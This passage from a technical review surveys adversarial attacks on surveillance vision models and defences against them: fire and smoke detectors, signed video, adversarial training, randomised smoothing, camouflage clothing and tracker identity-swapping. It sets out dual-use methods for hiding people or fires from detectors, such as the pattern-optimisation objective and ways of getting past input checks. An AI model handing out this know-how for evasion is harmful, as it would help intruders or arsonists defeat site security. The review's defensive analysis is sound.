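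The β of 0.495 published for YOLOv8n is also impossible under the stated formula. The model missed smoke in only 165 of the 1,661 images, and β is zero for all the others. Even if the cloud had turned every miss into a detection at every position, the average would be 165/1,661, or 0.099, a fifth of the published value. For RT-DETR-l, the maximum is 559/1,661, or 0.337, which is exactly the published value. Taken literally, this means that at every one of the 625 positions, the cloud made the model detect smoke in every image where it had missed it.

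Perhaps the researchers averaged β only over the missed images. Then 0.495 would be possible, but the match between 0.337 and the maximum would be a strange coincidence, and α would follow a different rule, since its value corresponds to nine flips among all 1,038,125 placements. The new boxes also rarely matched the cloud itself, with an IoU of at least 0.5 in only 32 and 98 placements. The runs with and without the cloud may have differed in some other way, such as the confidence threshold. The code is public, so somebody could check this by rerunning it. Until then, it is better not to use the β values.

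The version that Ide and Yang published in the journal *Fire* on 26 January 2025 contains the same figures and the same reversed reading, as does the revised preprint they posted on 7 April 2025. The journal's page for the article showed no correction in September 2025.

An attacker would choose where to put the cloud, so the relevant measure is how many images have at least one position that works. YOLOv8n's nine lost detections affected at most nine of the 1,496 images in which it had found smoke (0.6%). YOLOv8n boxed the cloud as smoke in at least one position in 32 images (1.9%), and RT-DETR-l did so in 91 (5.5%). Most of these positions were in the middle strip of the image, near the horizon, where the real smoke usually is. Since the cloud was typically close to real smoke, the alarm would have been justified and its location only slightly wrong.

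This result is only limited reassurance because it applies to one ordinary picture of a cloud. Sparse-RS, the query attack from the previous section, also changes only a tiny part of an image, yet it removed 77% of YOLOv11's detections. The comparison is rough because the models and images differ, but most of the gap probably comes from Sparse-RS searching for harmful pixels, which WARP does not do.

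### Four proposals for better training

Ide and Yang propose four kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing images to the training set. The first adds random noise at levels of about 0.1 to 0.4. The second pastes clouds into the middle strip and the sky to teach the model to tell clouds from smoke. The third combines images with and without smoke into collages, which shrinks plumes that are already small. The fourth compensates by cutting images into quarters and enlarging each one. Quarters without smoke also provide the smoke-free examples that the training data lack.

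Ide and Yang present no measurements to support the claim in their abstract that these techniques improve precision and robustness. They did not retrain either model with the augmented data, and they leave the analysis to future work. The only support they cite is an earlier study in which collages reduced false alarms.

Park and Lee measured how augmentation with simple transformations and synthetic images affected wildfire smoke detection by YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Their best model reached an average precision of 0.962 at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.33. They did not test accuracy under attack, which can differ from ordinary accuracy. A model trained on noisy images learns to ignore random noise, but this is weak evidence that it can resist a perturbation calculated to fool it.

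### A gradient attack on a fire classifier

*Channel Attention for Fire and Smoke Detection* applies the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack from the previous section, to a model that classifies photographs as fire, smoke or neither. The model builds on MobileNetV2, a small network suited to cameras and other devices with little computing power. An added attention module gives more weight to features that help recognise flames.

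The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 95% to 41%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three equally common classes. Of the attacked images that the model labelled as fire, only 37% showed fire. Of those it labelled as neither fire nor smoke, 59% showed fire or smoke. The researchers also used LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an image influenced an answer. Before the attack, the model relied mainly on the flames, and afterwards it relied mainly on areas towards the edge of the picture.

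This study is much closer to a real attack than WARP, and it shows that fire images are not naturally resistant to gradient methods. Its scope is narrow, though, with a test set of 300 photographs and a white-box attack that has direct access to the image data. The model classifies whole still photographs, so the study doesn't cover bounding boxes, video or the rules a site applies before raising an alarm. The researchers also trained a version with augmented images, which reached 97% accuracy on unaltered photographs. The attack results start from 95%, the accuracy without augmentation, so they don't show whether augmentation would have helped against the attack.

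### Failure on unfamiliar images

A fire classifier can lose just as much accuracy without an attacker. *Eyes on the Environment* (2025) reports how classifiers trained on one collection of fire images performed on others:

| Trained on | Same collection | Flame1 | Kaggle | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame2 | 99% | 40% | 44% | 23% |
| D-Fire | 98% | 40% | 32% | 11% |

Although Flame1 and Flame2 belong to the same family of datasets, accuracy fell to 40%, about the same as under the gradient attack on the other classifier. Some of the lowest values may partly reflect differences in labelling or class mix, because a model that has learned nothing useful should not do much worse than guessing. Other combinations worked well, and the D-Fire model, for instance, reached 90% on the FiSmo collection.

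This is probably a more urgent problem for buyers than adversarial attacks, since 98% accuracy on the manufacturer's own images is weak evidence of how well a detector will work in a particular warehouse. It also affects how to interpret attack experiments, because researchers who attack a model on images from the collection it was trained on start from an accuracy that the model might never reach on site.

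### Interference with the sensor itself

Conventional smoke detectors have no camera, so to deceive one, an attacker must change the sensor's reading. *Invisible Smoke* describes laboratory tests with intentional electromagnetic interference, in which a transmitter induces unwanted signals in a device's circuits. The researchers tested seven commercial smoke detectors and nine gas sensor modules. Without touching the devices, they triggered false alarms in some cases and suppressed alarms for real smoke in others. The interference acted on the test-button and amplifier circuits. The researchers stress that the results apply to the devices and conditions they tested and do not show that all smoke detectors are equally susceptible.

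The interference, which involves no trained model, falsifies the signal before any software evaluates it, so it works whether a fixed threshold or a neural network makes the decision. In a multi-sensor detector with a trained model, the model would receive a false smoke reading alongside genuine heat or gas readings. It might detect the contradiction, or it might have learned to give the most weight to the smoke sensor. There seems to be no published test of how such a model would react.

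### What has to be inferred from other detectors

Fire detection research has the least evidence on the attacks that would be easiest to carry out on site. No published experiment appears to have placed an adversarial patch, a pattern optimised to mislead a model, in front of a camera used to detect smoke or flames. There also seem to be no published tests of gradient attacks on dedicated indoor video fire detectors. WARP covers distant outdoor plumes, and the fire classifier uses a general collection of photographs.

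Claims about patches and fire detectors therefore rest on experiments with other targets, mainly people. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys and Van Ranst, 2019) showed that a person could hide from an object detector by holding a printed patch in front of their body. Hiding a fire is harder because an arsonist would have to put the patch beside or behind the place where the smoke will rise, and the growing plume would soon cover it or spread beyond its reach. But smoke also gives the model much weaker features than a person does, and even random noise badly degraded detection in WARP, which makes hiding a fire easier. It is not known which effect is stronger.

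The two tasks also differ in how long the attack must last. An intruder may need only a few seconds to cross the camera's view, but a fire keeps growing until somebody notices it, so an attack can usually only delay the alarm. A few minutes may be enough for an arsonist. None of these studies measured the delay, and a success rate per image does not show it.

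## Defences against altered input data

The most direct defence against an adversarial attack is to keep attackers out of the path between the sensor and the neural network. In case someone gets in anyway, the software can clean or check each image before analysing it, and the manufacturer can train a network that tolerates small changes.

### Signed video

Encryption stops outsiders from watching a video stream, but it doesn't always stop them from changing it. With some ciphers, flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data. Protecting the stream against changes requires authentication. An authenticated camera proves its identity with a secret key, ideally kept in a protected chip, so an attacker can't simply unplug the camera and connect a laptop in its place.

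A digital signature extends this proof to the images themselves. The camera calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for every few images and signs it with its secret key. The receiver recalculates the hash from the data it received and uses the camera's public key to check that it matches the signed one. Altering a single colour value by one brightness step changes the hash, so the check detects faint perturbations as easily as crude ones. It also requires no knowledge of the model or the attack method.

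A valid signature proves that someone with the camera's key signed exactly these data, but not that the data are recent. An attacker could replay old signed footage unless the signature also covers a time or a running number that the receiver checks. Someone who controls the camera's software can alter the images before the camera signs them. The signature will still be valid if an intruder holds a printed pattern or a screen showing an empty yard in front of the lens, because the recording itself is accurate. In the Shanghai tax fraud, checking for a genuine camera's signature could have exposed the substituted video, but not if a genuine camera had filmed the same video from a screen.

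To protect the alarm, the server must check the signature before the neural network processes the images and before other software resizes or recompresses them, because resizing and recompression also change the fingerprint. If the signature is checked only when someone exports footage as evidence, the check may prove tampering, but the alarm will already have failed. A failed check should also raise a fault alarm. If the server discards images that fail the check without raising one, an attacker can blind the camera by corrupting a few bits.

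SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026), from a research project on AI surveillance of ports, airports and other critical sites, describes a different check on the channel. The project's platform gives each sensor a trust score, which drops sharply if a camera's picture freezes, its calibration drifts or an approach sensor repeats old signals. The platform then isolates or ignores that sensor's data. This check targets crude substitutions such as frozen footage, but a faint perturbation would probably not affect the score. Ignoring a camera also leaves its area unwatched unless another sensor covers it.

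### Cleaning and checking images

Input cleaning is meant to destroy the perturbation before the image reaches the network. The software may blur the image slightly, compress it, reduce the number of colours or run it through a denoiser. Many perturbations depend on fine differences between neighbouring pixels, so even mild blurring can defeat an attack if the attacker did not account for it.

A white-box attacker can account for the cleaning by treating the blur as one more layer and computing the gradient through the blur and the network together. Some cleaning steps, such as rounding colour values, have no useful gradient, but Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique that replaces such a step with a smooth approximation when the attacker works backwards through the network. If the software cleans each image in a random way, he can average the gradient over many random versions. Cleaning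 also removes genuine detail, including the faint textures that smoke detectors rely on.

An input check looks for signs of manipulation without changing the image. SINTRA lists three methods. The first compares the statistics of incoming images with those of clean training images. The second measures how uncertain the model is, for instance by comparing several models. The third trains a small extra model to separate clean images from attacked ones.

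The attacker can mislead the check along with the detector. If C is the check's suspicion score, he maximises

L(x + r, y) − λ · C(x + r)

where L is the detector's loss, x the image, r the perturbation and y the correct answer, as before. The weight λ sets how much he cares about looking harmless. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published checks, and later work showed that recognising adversarial images is as difficult as building a model that withstands them.

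A check for altered images needs an extremely low false-alarm rate because it runs on every image, even when there is no attack. A camera that delivers 25 images a second produces 2.16 million a day. If the check wrongly flags one in a thousand, that camera alone causes 2,160 false warnings a day. The site could reduce these by requiring several flagged images in a row, but an attacker who needs to alter only a few images may then go undetected.

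### How defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation looked almost perfect as a defence but failed. The developer trains a first network, dividing its scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. This makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer then trains a second network to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using that network.

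In the original results, as summarised in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025), defensive distillation reduced the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. It also reduced the gradients that the attacker needed by a factor of 10³⁰.

An invented example shows where such a number can come from. Suppose the second network's score for "person" is 75 higher than its score for "no person". Dividing the scores by a temperature of 15 reduces the difference to 5, which gives "no person" a probability of 0.007. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, the difference is 75 again, and the probability falls to about 3 × 10⁻³³. The gradient of the loss shrinks by a similar factor. At the numerical precision neural networks normally use, the probability of "person" rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to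 0, so the gradient no longer gives the fast gradient sign method a direction in which to change the input.

However, the scores still depend on the pixels. The Carlini–Wagner attack can use the scores directly, before the network converts them to probabilities, because their gradient is intact. In the example, the score difference and its rate of change with respect to the pixels are both 15 times larger than before, so roughly the same perturbation brings the difference to zero. Vassilev and colleagues report that the attack was effective against defensive distillation.

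The original tests used attacks that took no account of the defence. Published defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Vassilev and colleagues cite a team led by Tramèr that bypassed 13 published defences and argued that researchers should design an adaptive attack for each new defence instead of rerunning well-known attacks.

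Readers of a manufacturer's test report can look for two warning signs. The first is an attack that fails even when it may change every pixel by any amount. Such an attack could turn the whole image grey, so if it fails, it is broken. The second is that black-box query attacks succeed more often than white-box gradient attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this result suggests that the defence has probably only hidden the gradient.

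### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows the network attacked images during training, together with the correct answers. Mądry and colleagues, whose projected gradient descent attack appeared earlier, developed it into a problem with two opposing goals:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over r of L(θ, x + r, y) ], with |rᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss small even for the most harmful perturbations.

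Each round of adversarial training attacks a small batch of training images with several steps of projected gradient descent, then adjusts the weights once to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The attacks have to be recalculated throughout training because old perturbations become less effective as the weights change. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual, although researchers have found variants that need less.

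An object detector's loss measures errors in both the class and the position of each box. An attack can increase either part, so adversarial training also requires choosing which part to attack. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) trained the SSD detector on both types of attack and tested it on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. They also combined adversarial training with a change to the network's design, explained below the table. All values are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

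| Test images | Ordinary SSD | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and changed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.7 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| Attack on class, used in training | 0.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Attack on position, used in training | 1.7 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| Removing boxes | 0.9 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Adding boxes | 0.7 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Changing classes | 0.5 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The attacks could change each image by an overall distance of at most 5, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Spread evenly over an image of 300 by 300 pixels, a change of this size shifts each colour value by about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. Without adversarial training, the detector failed almost completely, but with it the detector kept about half of its accuracy against most of the attacks. The training also lowered the score on unaltered images by 14.6 points, a loss that would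 affect a site every day, whether or not anyone attacked it. Training details matter too, as a version closer to the original recipe, with a common component called batch normalisation, reached only 46.6 on unaltered images.

The changed design limits how much each layer can amplify a difference between two images. A tiny perturbation could grow 65,536-fold if each of 16 layers doubled it, whereas a strict limit would stop it from growing at all. The version in the table applies the limit loosely and leaves the part that positions the boxes unrestricted. It did slightly worse against the attacks used in training but better against the others, which matters because real attackers may use attacks that the developer did not choose.

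Without adversarial training, the same design looks even better on KITTI, a set of street scenes, but the limit on the distance was only 1 and the images were larger. It scored 80.0 on unaltered images, against 79.8 for the ordinary detector, and 76.3 under an attack that removes boxes, against 32.7. At 1024 by 1024 pixels, a distance of 1 is enough to change about 65,000 of the 3.1 million colour values by one brightness step. When Lébé and colleagues tripled the limit, the score under attack fell to 43.2. Small objects were harder to protect. On aerial images of distant runways, a stricter version of the design scored 94.8 without an attack and 47.7 under the one that removes boxes. A new plume of smoke or a person at the far end of a fence may pose the same difficulty.

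A manufacturer can build a detector on a backbone that has already gone through adversarial training. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) reports that such detectors resist attacks much better. Under an attack on classification, the detector FCOS scored 7.5 points higher in average precision than with an earlier method. The modified design of Lébé and colleagues can't use ordinary pretrained backbones, which is a drawback for a company with few training images.

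RobustDet combines several of these ideas. One component classifies an image as genuine or attacked. RobustDet adjusts the network's weights accordingly and reconstructs a clean version of an attacked image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports that RobustDet beat two earlier forms of adversarial training, but in its best result the mAP on attacked images was still 20 points lower than on genuine ones. The component that classifies images is an input check, so a fair test would have to attack it as well.

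Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. A detector trained to tolerate faint changes across the whole image may still fail when an attack such as Sparse-RS strongly alters a few pixels.

### Guarantees through random noise

The results so far show only that particular attacks failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the model's answer, whichever method the attacker uses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave such a proof for models that assign one label to an image.

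Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and lets the network label them all. The most frequent label wins. A small perturbation moves the centre of this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap and the vote can't change much. If the winning label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with an overall distance below R can change the winner:

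R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the strength of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. For a yes-or-no question, the formula shortens to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "person", R is 0.64. If 99% do, it is 1.16. The software has to estimate these shares from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%.

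On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the defence could guarantee a correct label for 49% of the images against changes up to a distance of 0.5, for 37% up to 1 and for 12% up to 3. Stronger noise extends the guarantee to larger distances but blurs the differences between classes. The model that achieved the 49% labelled about 67% of unaltered images correctly, and the model that achieved the 12% about 44%.

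These distances are small. Within a distance of 1, an attacker can change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each. The attacks in the earlier section that changed every value by up to 8 steps can reach a distance of about 12 on a 224 by 224 pixel image. That is far beyond any of these guarantees, though the model might still resist such attacks.

Guarantees are much harder to give for boxes than for labels. The list of boxes can differ in length and order between noisy copies of the same image, so the software must first work out which boxes belong together. It also can't settle a box's position by a vote, as it can with a label. If half the copies show a box on the left and half show it on the right, averaging the positions gives a box in the middle, where there may be nothing.

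In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used the median instead, which extreme values barely affect. They grouped the boxes by class and rough location, sorted them and took the median of each coordinate over 2,000 noisy copies. With their settings, an attacker could not move a coordinate outside the range between roughly the 7th and 93rd percentiles of the noisy results. They counted a box as guaranteed if its class could not change and even the worst position within these ranges overlapped the correct box with an IoU above 0.5.

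For YOLOv3, this defence reduced average precision on unaltered images from 48.7% to about 32%. Without a denoiser in front of the detector, that precision would have been about 9%. The guaranteed average precision was only about 4%, and the guarantee covered alterations with a distance below 0.36, enough to change one colour value by about 92 on the 0–255 scale. An actual attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, so the detector is probably more robust than the guarantee indicates, although this attack took only 20 steps and estimated its gradient from five noisy samples.

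Most alarms don't need such exact boxes. If the site only needs to know whether anyone is inside a marked zone, the manufacturer could treat that as a yes-or-no question and use the simpler guarantee for labels. Smoke would remain difficult because smoothing with a σ of 0.25 adds noise of about 64 brightness steps, several times stronger than the noise that badly impaired the smoke detectors tested by Ide and Yang. Training on noisy images would help, but a thin plume might still disappear in the noise.

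### What a camera can run in real time

A camera running at 25 images a second has 40 milliseconds per image for both detection and any defence. Signature checks fit easily within that time, since one signature can cover several images. Adversarial training is expensive for the manufacturer, but the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design. Lébé and colleagues report that their changed design took about twice as long to train but no longer to run. They did not test it on camera hardware, where chips often speed up only the most common network operations and manufacturers often round the weights to save memory.

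Smoothing requires too much computation for such a camera. The method of Chiang and colleagues would need 50,000 runs of the network every second. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. Predicting a label without certification, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds, but that is still nearly four times too slow, and the model gave no answer for 12% of images. The site's operator would have to decide whether a missing answer should raise an alarm.

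A server could smooth only the images in which the camera has already reported something. This would help filter out false alarms, but the server would never receive images in which the camera had missed a fire or an intruder. For fire, the server could instead examine one image from each camera every few seconds, because a fire will still be there in the next image. This would be less reliable for intruders, who might leave the camera's view between images.

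For most cameras, it therefore makes sense to secure the stream first, then consider adversarial training if the loss of accuracy on ordinary images is acceptable. A site with reliable authentication and a well-protected server may reasonably decide that the loss isn't acceptable, since the training would help only after an attacker had broken in.

### The SINTRA project's plan

SINTRA is a surveillance project whose systems are designed to detect falls, abandoned luggage, fire, smoke and theft, among other things. It recommends a combination of adversarial training, varied and noisy training images, input checks and network designs that better resist altered inputs. Sensor fusion, which combines evidence from cameras and other sensors, is mainly a defence against physical attacks.

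Temporal validation requires an event to persist over several images before it raises an alert. For fire and smoke, one detection program requires detections in a set number of recent images and consistent movement in the same region, to rule out reflections and glare. This needs almost no computing power and makes false alarms harder to cause, because altering a single image is no longer enough.

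Temporal validation can also make it easier to hide an intruder or a fire, although the project presents it as a defence against attacks that make intruders invisible. If the software requires a fire in eight of ten images, an attacker can suppress the alarm by hiding the fire in only three. SINTRA's tracking software can follow objects across some missed detections, which may reduce this weakness, but the project gives no figures for it. An attacker who can write to the video stream can alter every image anyway.

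The report contains no measurements of robustness, such as accuracy under attack, attack success rates, or comparisons of a system with and without a defence. It says that the project's models should be tested against white-box, black-box, transfer and adaptive attacks, but presents no results. It also warns that stronger attacks have broken many earlier defences, yet a few pages later it recommends defensive distillation, one of the best-known of those broken defences.

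Some of the proposed responses to an attack need testing as much as the defences do. SINTRA suggests that software could respond to suspicious data by automatically raising the confidence required for an alert. An intruder could exploit this by deliberately making the data look suspicious, then crossing the yard while the threshold is high. SINTRA's other suggestions, switching to a simpler backup model and asking a person to check, avoid this problem as long as the backup can detect the intruder and somebody is available to look.

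## Physical objects that mislead cameras and scanners

An attacker who wears a printed pattern or packs an object in a suitcase needs no access to the image data, but cannot set the exact values the neural network receives. Printing, the scene and the camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the network.

### From the printed pattern to the model

The adversarial attacks described earlier often changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 steps. A change that faint would hardly survive on a printed shirt. Printers reproduce only some of the colours a screen can show, and a street lamp or low sun shifts those colours. The camera then adjusts the white balance, suppresses noise, sharpens edges and compresses the image. Attackers who work with real objects therefore use patterns that people can see, making them as strong as they like within a limited area.

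Cameras capture less detail at greater distances. A person who is 240 pixels tall at 3 metres is 80 pixels tall at 9 metres and 48 at 15 metres. If the software shrinks a full-HD image to a width of 640 pixels, these heights fall to 80, 27 and 16. A stripe six pixels wide in the original image at 3 metres shrinks to two pixels. At 9 metres, the same stripe is less than one pixel wide in the smaller image and blurs into its neighbours.

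Angle and movement distort the pattern further. From 60 degrees to the side, a flat pattern looks half as wide as from the front. Folds in the cloth hide some parts of the pattern and bend others, and the wearer's arms may cover parts of it too.

### Optimising for many conditions at once

The usual answer to these distortions is expectation over transformation, which optimises the pattern for its average effect under many random conditions. For a pattern meant to hide a person, the objective can be written as:

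minimise over p: E[ S(A(x, t(p))) ] + λ · V(p)

- p is the pattern.
- x is a randomly chosen image of a scene with a person in it.
- t is a random transformation, which may turn, shrink, blur or darken the pattern.
- A inserts the transformed pattern into the scene.
- S is the detector's confidence score for the person.
- E is the average over many random scenes and transformations.
- V adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the pattern, so it penalises fine speckle that a printer or lens would lose. It is a common addition to the basic method, and the weight λ sets how much it counts.

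In each round, the attacker samples a few scenes and transformations, computes the average score, and works backwards through the network and the transformations to find how changes to the pattern would affect that score. This is the gradient calculation from the section on altered input data, with the transformations treated as extra layers. To cause a false alarm, the attacker would instead raise the score of a detection box where there is nothing to detect.

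An invented example shows what the average achieves. An attacker compares three patterns against a detector with an alarm threshold of 0.5:

| Pattern | Score close up | Score far away | Score from the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

Optimising an attack on a single close-up would yield pattern A, which fails in the other two conditions. Expectation over transformation yields C, although only B keeps its wearer below the threshold in all three conditions. An intruder crossing a yard passes through many distances and angles, and a pattern with a good average may not protect him at the worst of them. The success rates in research papers are also averages of this kind.

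The method also prepares the pattern only for conditions the attacker simulated. In an early demonstration, described in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a neural network classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. The turtle was rigid, but clothing moves with its wearer, so newer studies render a complete clothed figure on the computer and optimise the pattern from all sides.

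### From a printed patch to clothing

Thys and Van Ranst introduced a hand-held patch in 2019. In 2020, other researchers put patterns on a T-shirt, simulating how cloth deforms, but the shirt worked only from the front. Textures introduced in 2022 repeat across a whole garment, so part of the pattern faces the camera from any direction. Versions that resemble ordinary camouflage followed in 2023.

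*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these attacks in simulation. The researchers placed a computer-generated person in street scenes with sun, rain, dusk and darkness, and counted how often the detector YOLOv5 missed the person. Their own camouflage succeeded in 97.5% of cases. The 2019 patch succeeded in 12.6%, about the same as an unoptimised random camouflage pattern (12.8%). When they repeated the 2019 patch over all the clothing, its success rate rose to 62.1%, which means that much of the progress since 2019 comes from covering more of the body.

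A separate simulation varied the distance:

| Distance | *AdvTiles* camouflage | Random camouflage | 2019 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 1.4% |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 6.3% |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 13.9% |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 21.7% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 28.1% |

The detector misses more people when they are small in the image, so both the 2019 patch and the random camouflage seem to improve with distance. The random camouflage beats the patch at every distance. The optimised camouflage beats the random one by 79 percentage points at 3 metres but only 29 at 9 metres. These distances don't transfer directly to a real site, because a longer lens or a sharper camera gives both the person and the pattern more pixels.

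Security cameras usually look down from a pole or a ceiling, and this angle also weakens the attacks. When the simulated viewpoint rose from 5 to 30 degrees, the success rate of the *AdvTiles* camouflage fell from 98.8% to 88.9%, and the rate for the best-known earlier camouflage fell from 47.0% to 15.1%.

Wang, Long and colleagues also had the clothing made and filmed people wearing it indoors and outdoors. It evaded the detector in over 90% of images from most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main text does not give the number of people, cameras or distances tested, so the figure is weak evidence of how the clothing would perform on other people at other sites.

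### Small tests with willing participants

Physical tests of this kind usually involve few people. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports averages over two people, filmed as they turned in circles. Such a video yields hundreds of images, but they all show the same body in the same light, so they amount to far fewer independent trials.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best from directly in front and less well from 30 degrees to either side. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 18 succeed, for example, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 68% and 99%.

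The participants also cooperate. They know where the camera is, stay in view and do not carry a ladder or a bag that covers the pattern. In most of these tests, the researchers also know the model and can print another design if one fails. An intruder facing an unknown product may get only one attempt, but he can choose his moment and approach, whereas the researchers deliberately include unfavourable angles in their averages.

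A test with one camera may also be weak evidence about others, because manufacturers process images differently. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a review of the field, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) conclude that success with one camera or at one distance cannot support strong claims about real use. They recommend that researchers also report whether an attack lasts over time, whether it works on all the sensors a site uses and whether somebody could plausibly wear or carry it.

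### When a successful attack still raises the alarm

Researchers and alarm systems count detections differently. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* counts an attack as successful if no box labelled "person" overlaps the correct box with an IoU above 0.5. If the detector draws a box around only the wearer's legs, the attack may meet that criterion, but an intrusion detector needs only a rough box and would probably still raise the alarm.

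Results from Wang, Long and colleagues suggest that camouflage that hides a person from a detector may still set off an alarm by causing false detections. With their camouflage, the detector found only 2.5% of the people, and just 24.8% of its "person" boxes were correct. If each of the 1,216 test images contained one target person, the detector drew about 30 correct boxes and 90 wrong ones. A rival pattern, repeated over all the clothing, hid almost as many people (97.2%) but would have produced about 370 wrong boxes by the same calculation, which might have set off the alarm in almost a third of the images.

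The confidence threshold matters just as much. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, tested clothing against an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking complete pictures. They counted whole sequences, so a detection anywhere in a sequence counted against the attack:

| Confidence threshold | Sequences without a detection, indoors | Outdoors |
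|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.3% | 46.0% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.01 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

The clothing looks like a serious threat at a threshold of 0.25 but hardly ever hides its wearer at 0.01. A threshold that low would cause many false alarms, but the table shows that a success rate is almost meaningless unless the threshold is reported with it.

The detector in this test also performed poorly without the attack. Its average precision indoors for people in ordinary clothes was at most 19.2 out of 100. It had been trained on traffic recordings, so part of the attack's success may reflect the unfamiliar setting.

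### Tracking people across images

Many surveillance systems follow people from one image to the next. The tracker gives each person an identity number, predicts where the box around that person will be in the next image, and matches its predictions with the new detections, mainly by how much the boxes overlap. If a detection is briefly missing, the tracker can keep the identity and match it to the person when they are detected again.

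Tracking objects from one image to the next makes brief failures of the detector much less useful to an intruder. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which an attack on the detector had to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive images to affect the tracker. At 25 images a second, the attack would have to last 2.4 seconds and allow at most one detection.

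If each image were an independent trial, an attack that hides a person in 90% of images would have only a 1.4% chance of hiding him in at least 59 out of 60. But successes and failures come in runs, because neighbouring images look alike. A person may stay hidden for several seconds while he faces the camera, then reappear for a whole second when he turns. The average success rate doesn't measure how long these runs last.

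Wang, Man and colleagues write that no attack on a detector has reached the required 98%. Some newer attacks have reached it in simulation, including the *AdvTiles* camouflage from certain angles, but those rates come from separate images, not one continuous walk.

Their own attack targets the tracker and leaves the detector alone. A tracker typically assumes that people continue at about the same speed and in the same direction. The attacker breaks this assumption by how he moves near another person, and the tracker then assigns the attacker's identity number to that person. In simulation, where the attacker knew the tracker and a computer planned his path, the attack worked every time. The same paths also worked against five other trackers, with success rates of up to 93%. When people tried simplified movements in real scenes, the success rate was at most 45%.

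The system still draws boxes around both people during the attack, so an alarm for a person in a forbidden zone would still sound. The attack would mainly help someone whom guards are already following, because the system would point the guards to the wrong person. Swapping identities could also restart the count at a site that raises an alarm only after the same person has stayed in a zone for a certain time, although Wang, Man and colleagues did not test such rules.

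### A patch that adds people

Most physical attacks are meant to cause missed detections, but *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a printable patch that makes the detector report people who do not exist. The patch is optimised to produce a false box with roughly the size and position of the real person's box, and to lower the real box's score. The tracker may then assign the person's identity to the patch.

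Long and colleagues tested the patch on two trackers, ByteTrack and FairMOT, with four collections of street and traffic videos. They inserted it digitally and measured the increase in false boxes and identity switches. The attack succeeded against both trackers. They also filmed printed patches, but reported only examples, not success rates. There is therefore less evidence for physical attacks that cause false alarms than for physical attacks that cause missed detections.

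A person also has to carry the patch, so the test doesn't show whether a poster on a fence could set off an intrusion alarm in an empty yard. A life-size photograph of a person might do so without any optimisation. But an operator would immediately recognise the photograph as the cause of the alarm, unlike an abstract pattern.

A false alarm caused by a physical object is easier to trace than an adversarial one. The object stays in the scene and in the recording, and a guard who goes to the spot can remove it, so someone who wants to wear down the operators over several weeks would have to keep returning to the site.

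### Cameras that measure heat

Outdoor sites often use thermal cameras because they work in complete darkness. These cameras record the heat that surfaces give off. Two colours printed on the same fabric usually have almost the same temperature, so a pattern that hides its wearer from an ordinary camera does not show up in the thermal image. To fool a thermal detector, clothing has to change how warm different parts of the body appear.

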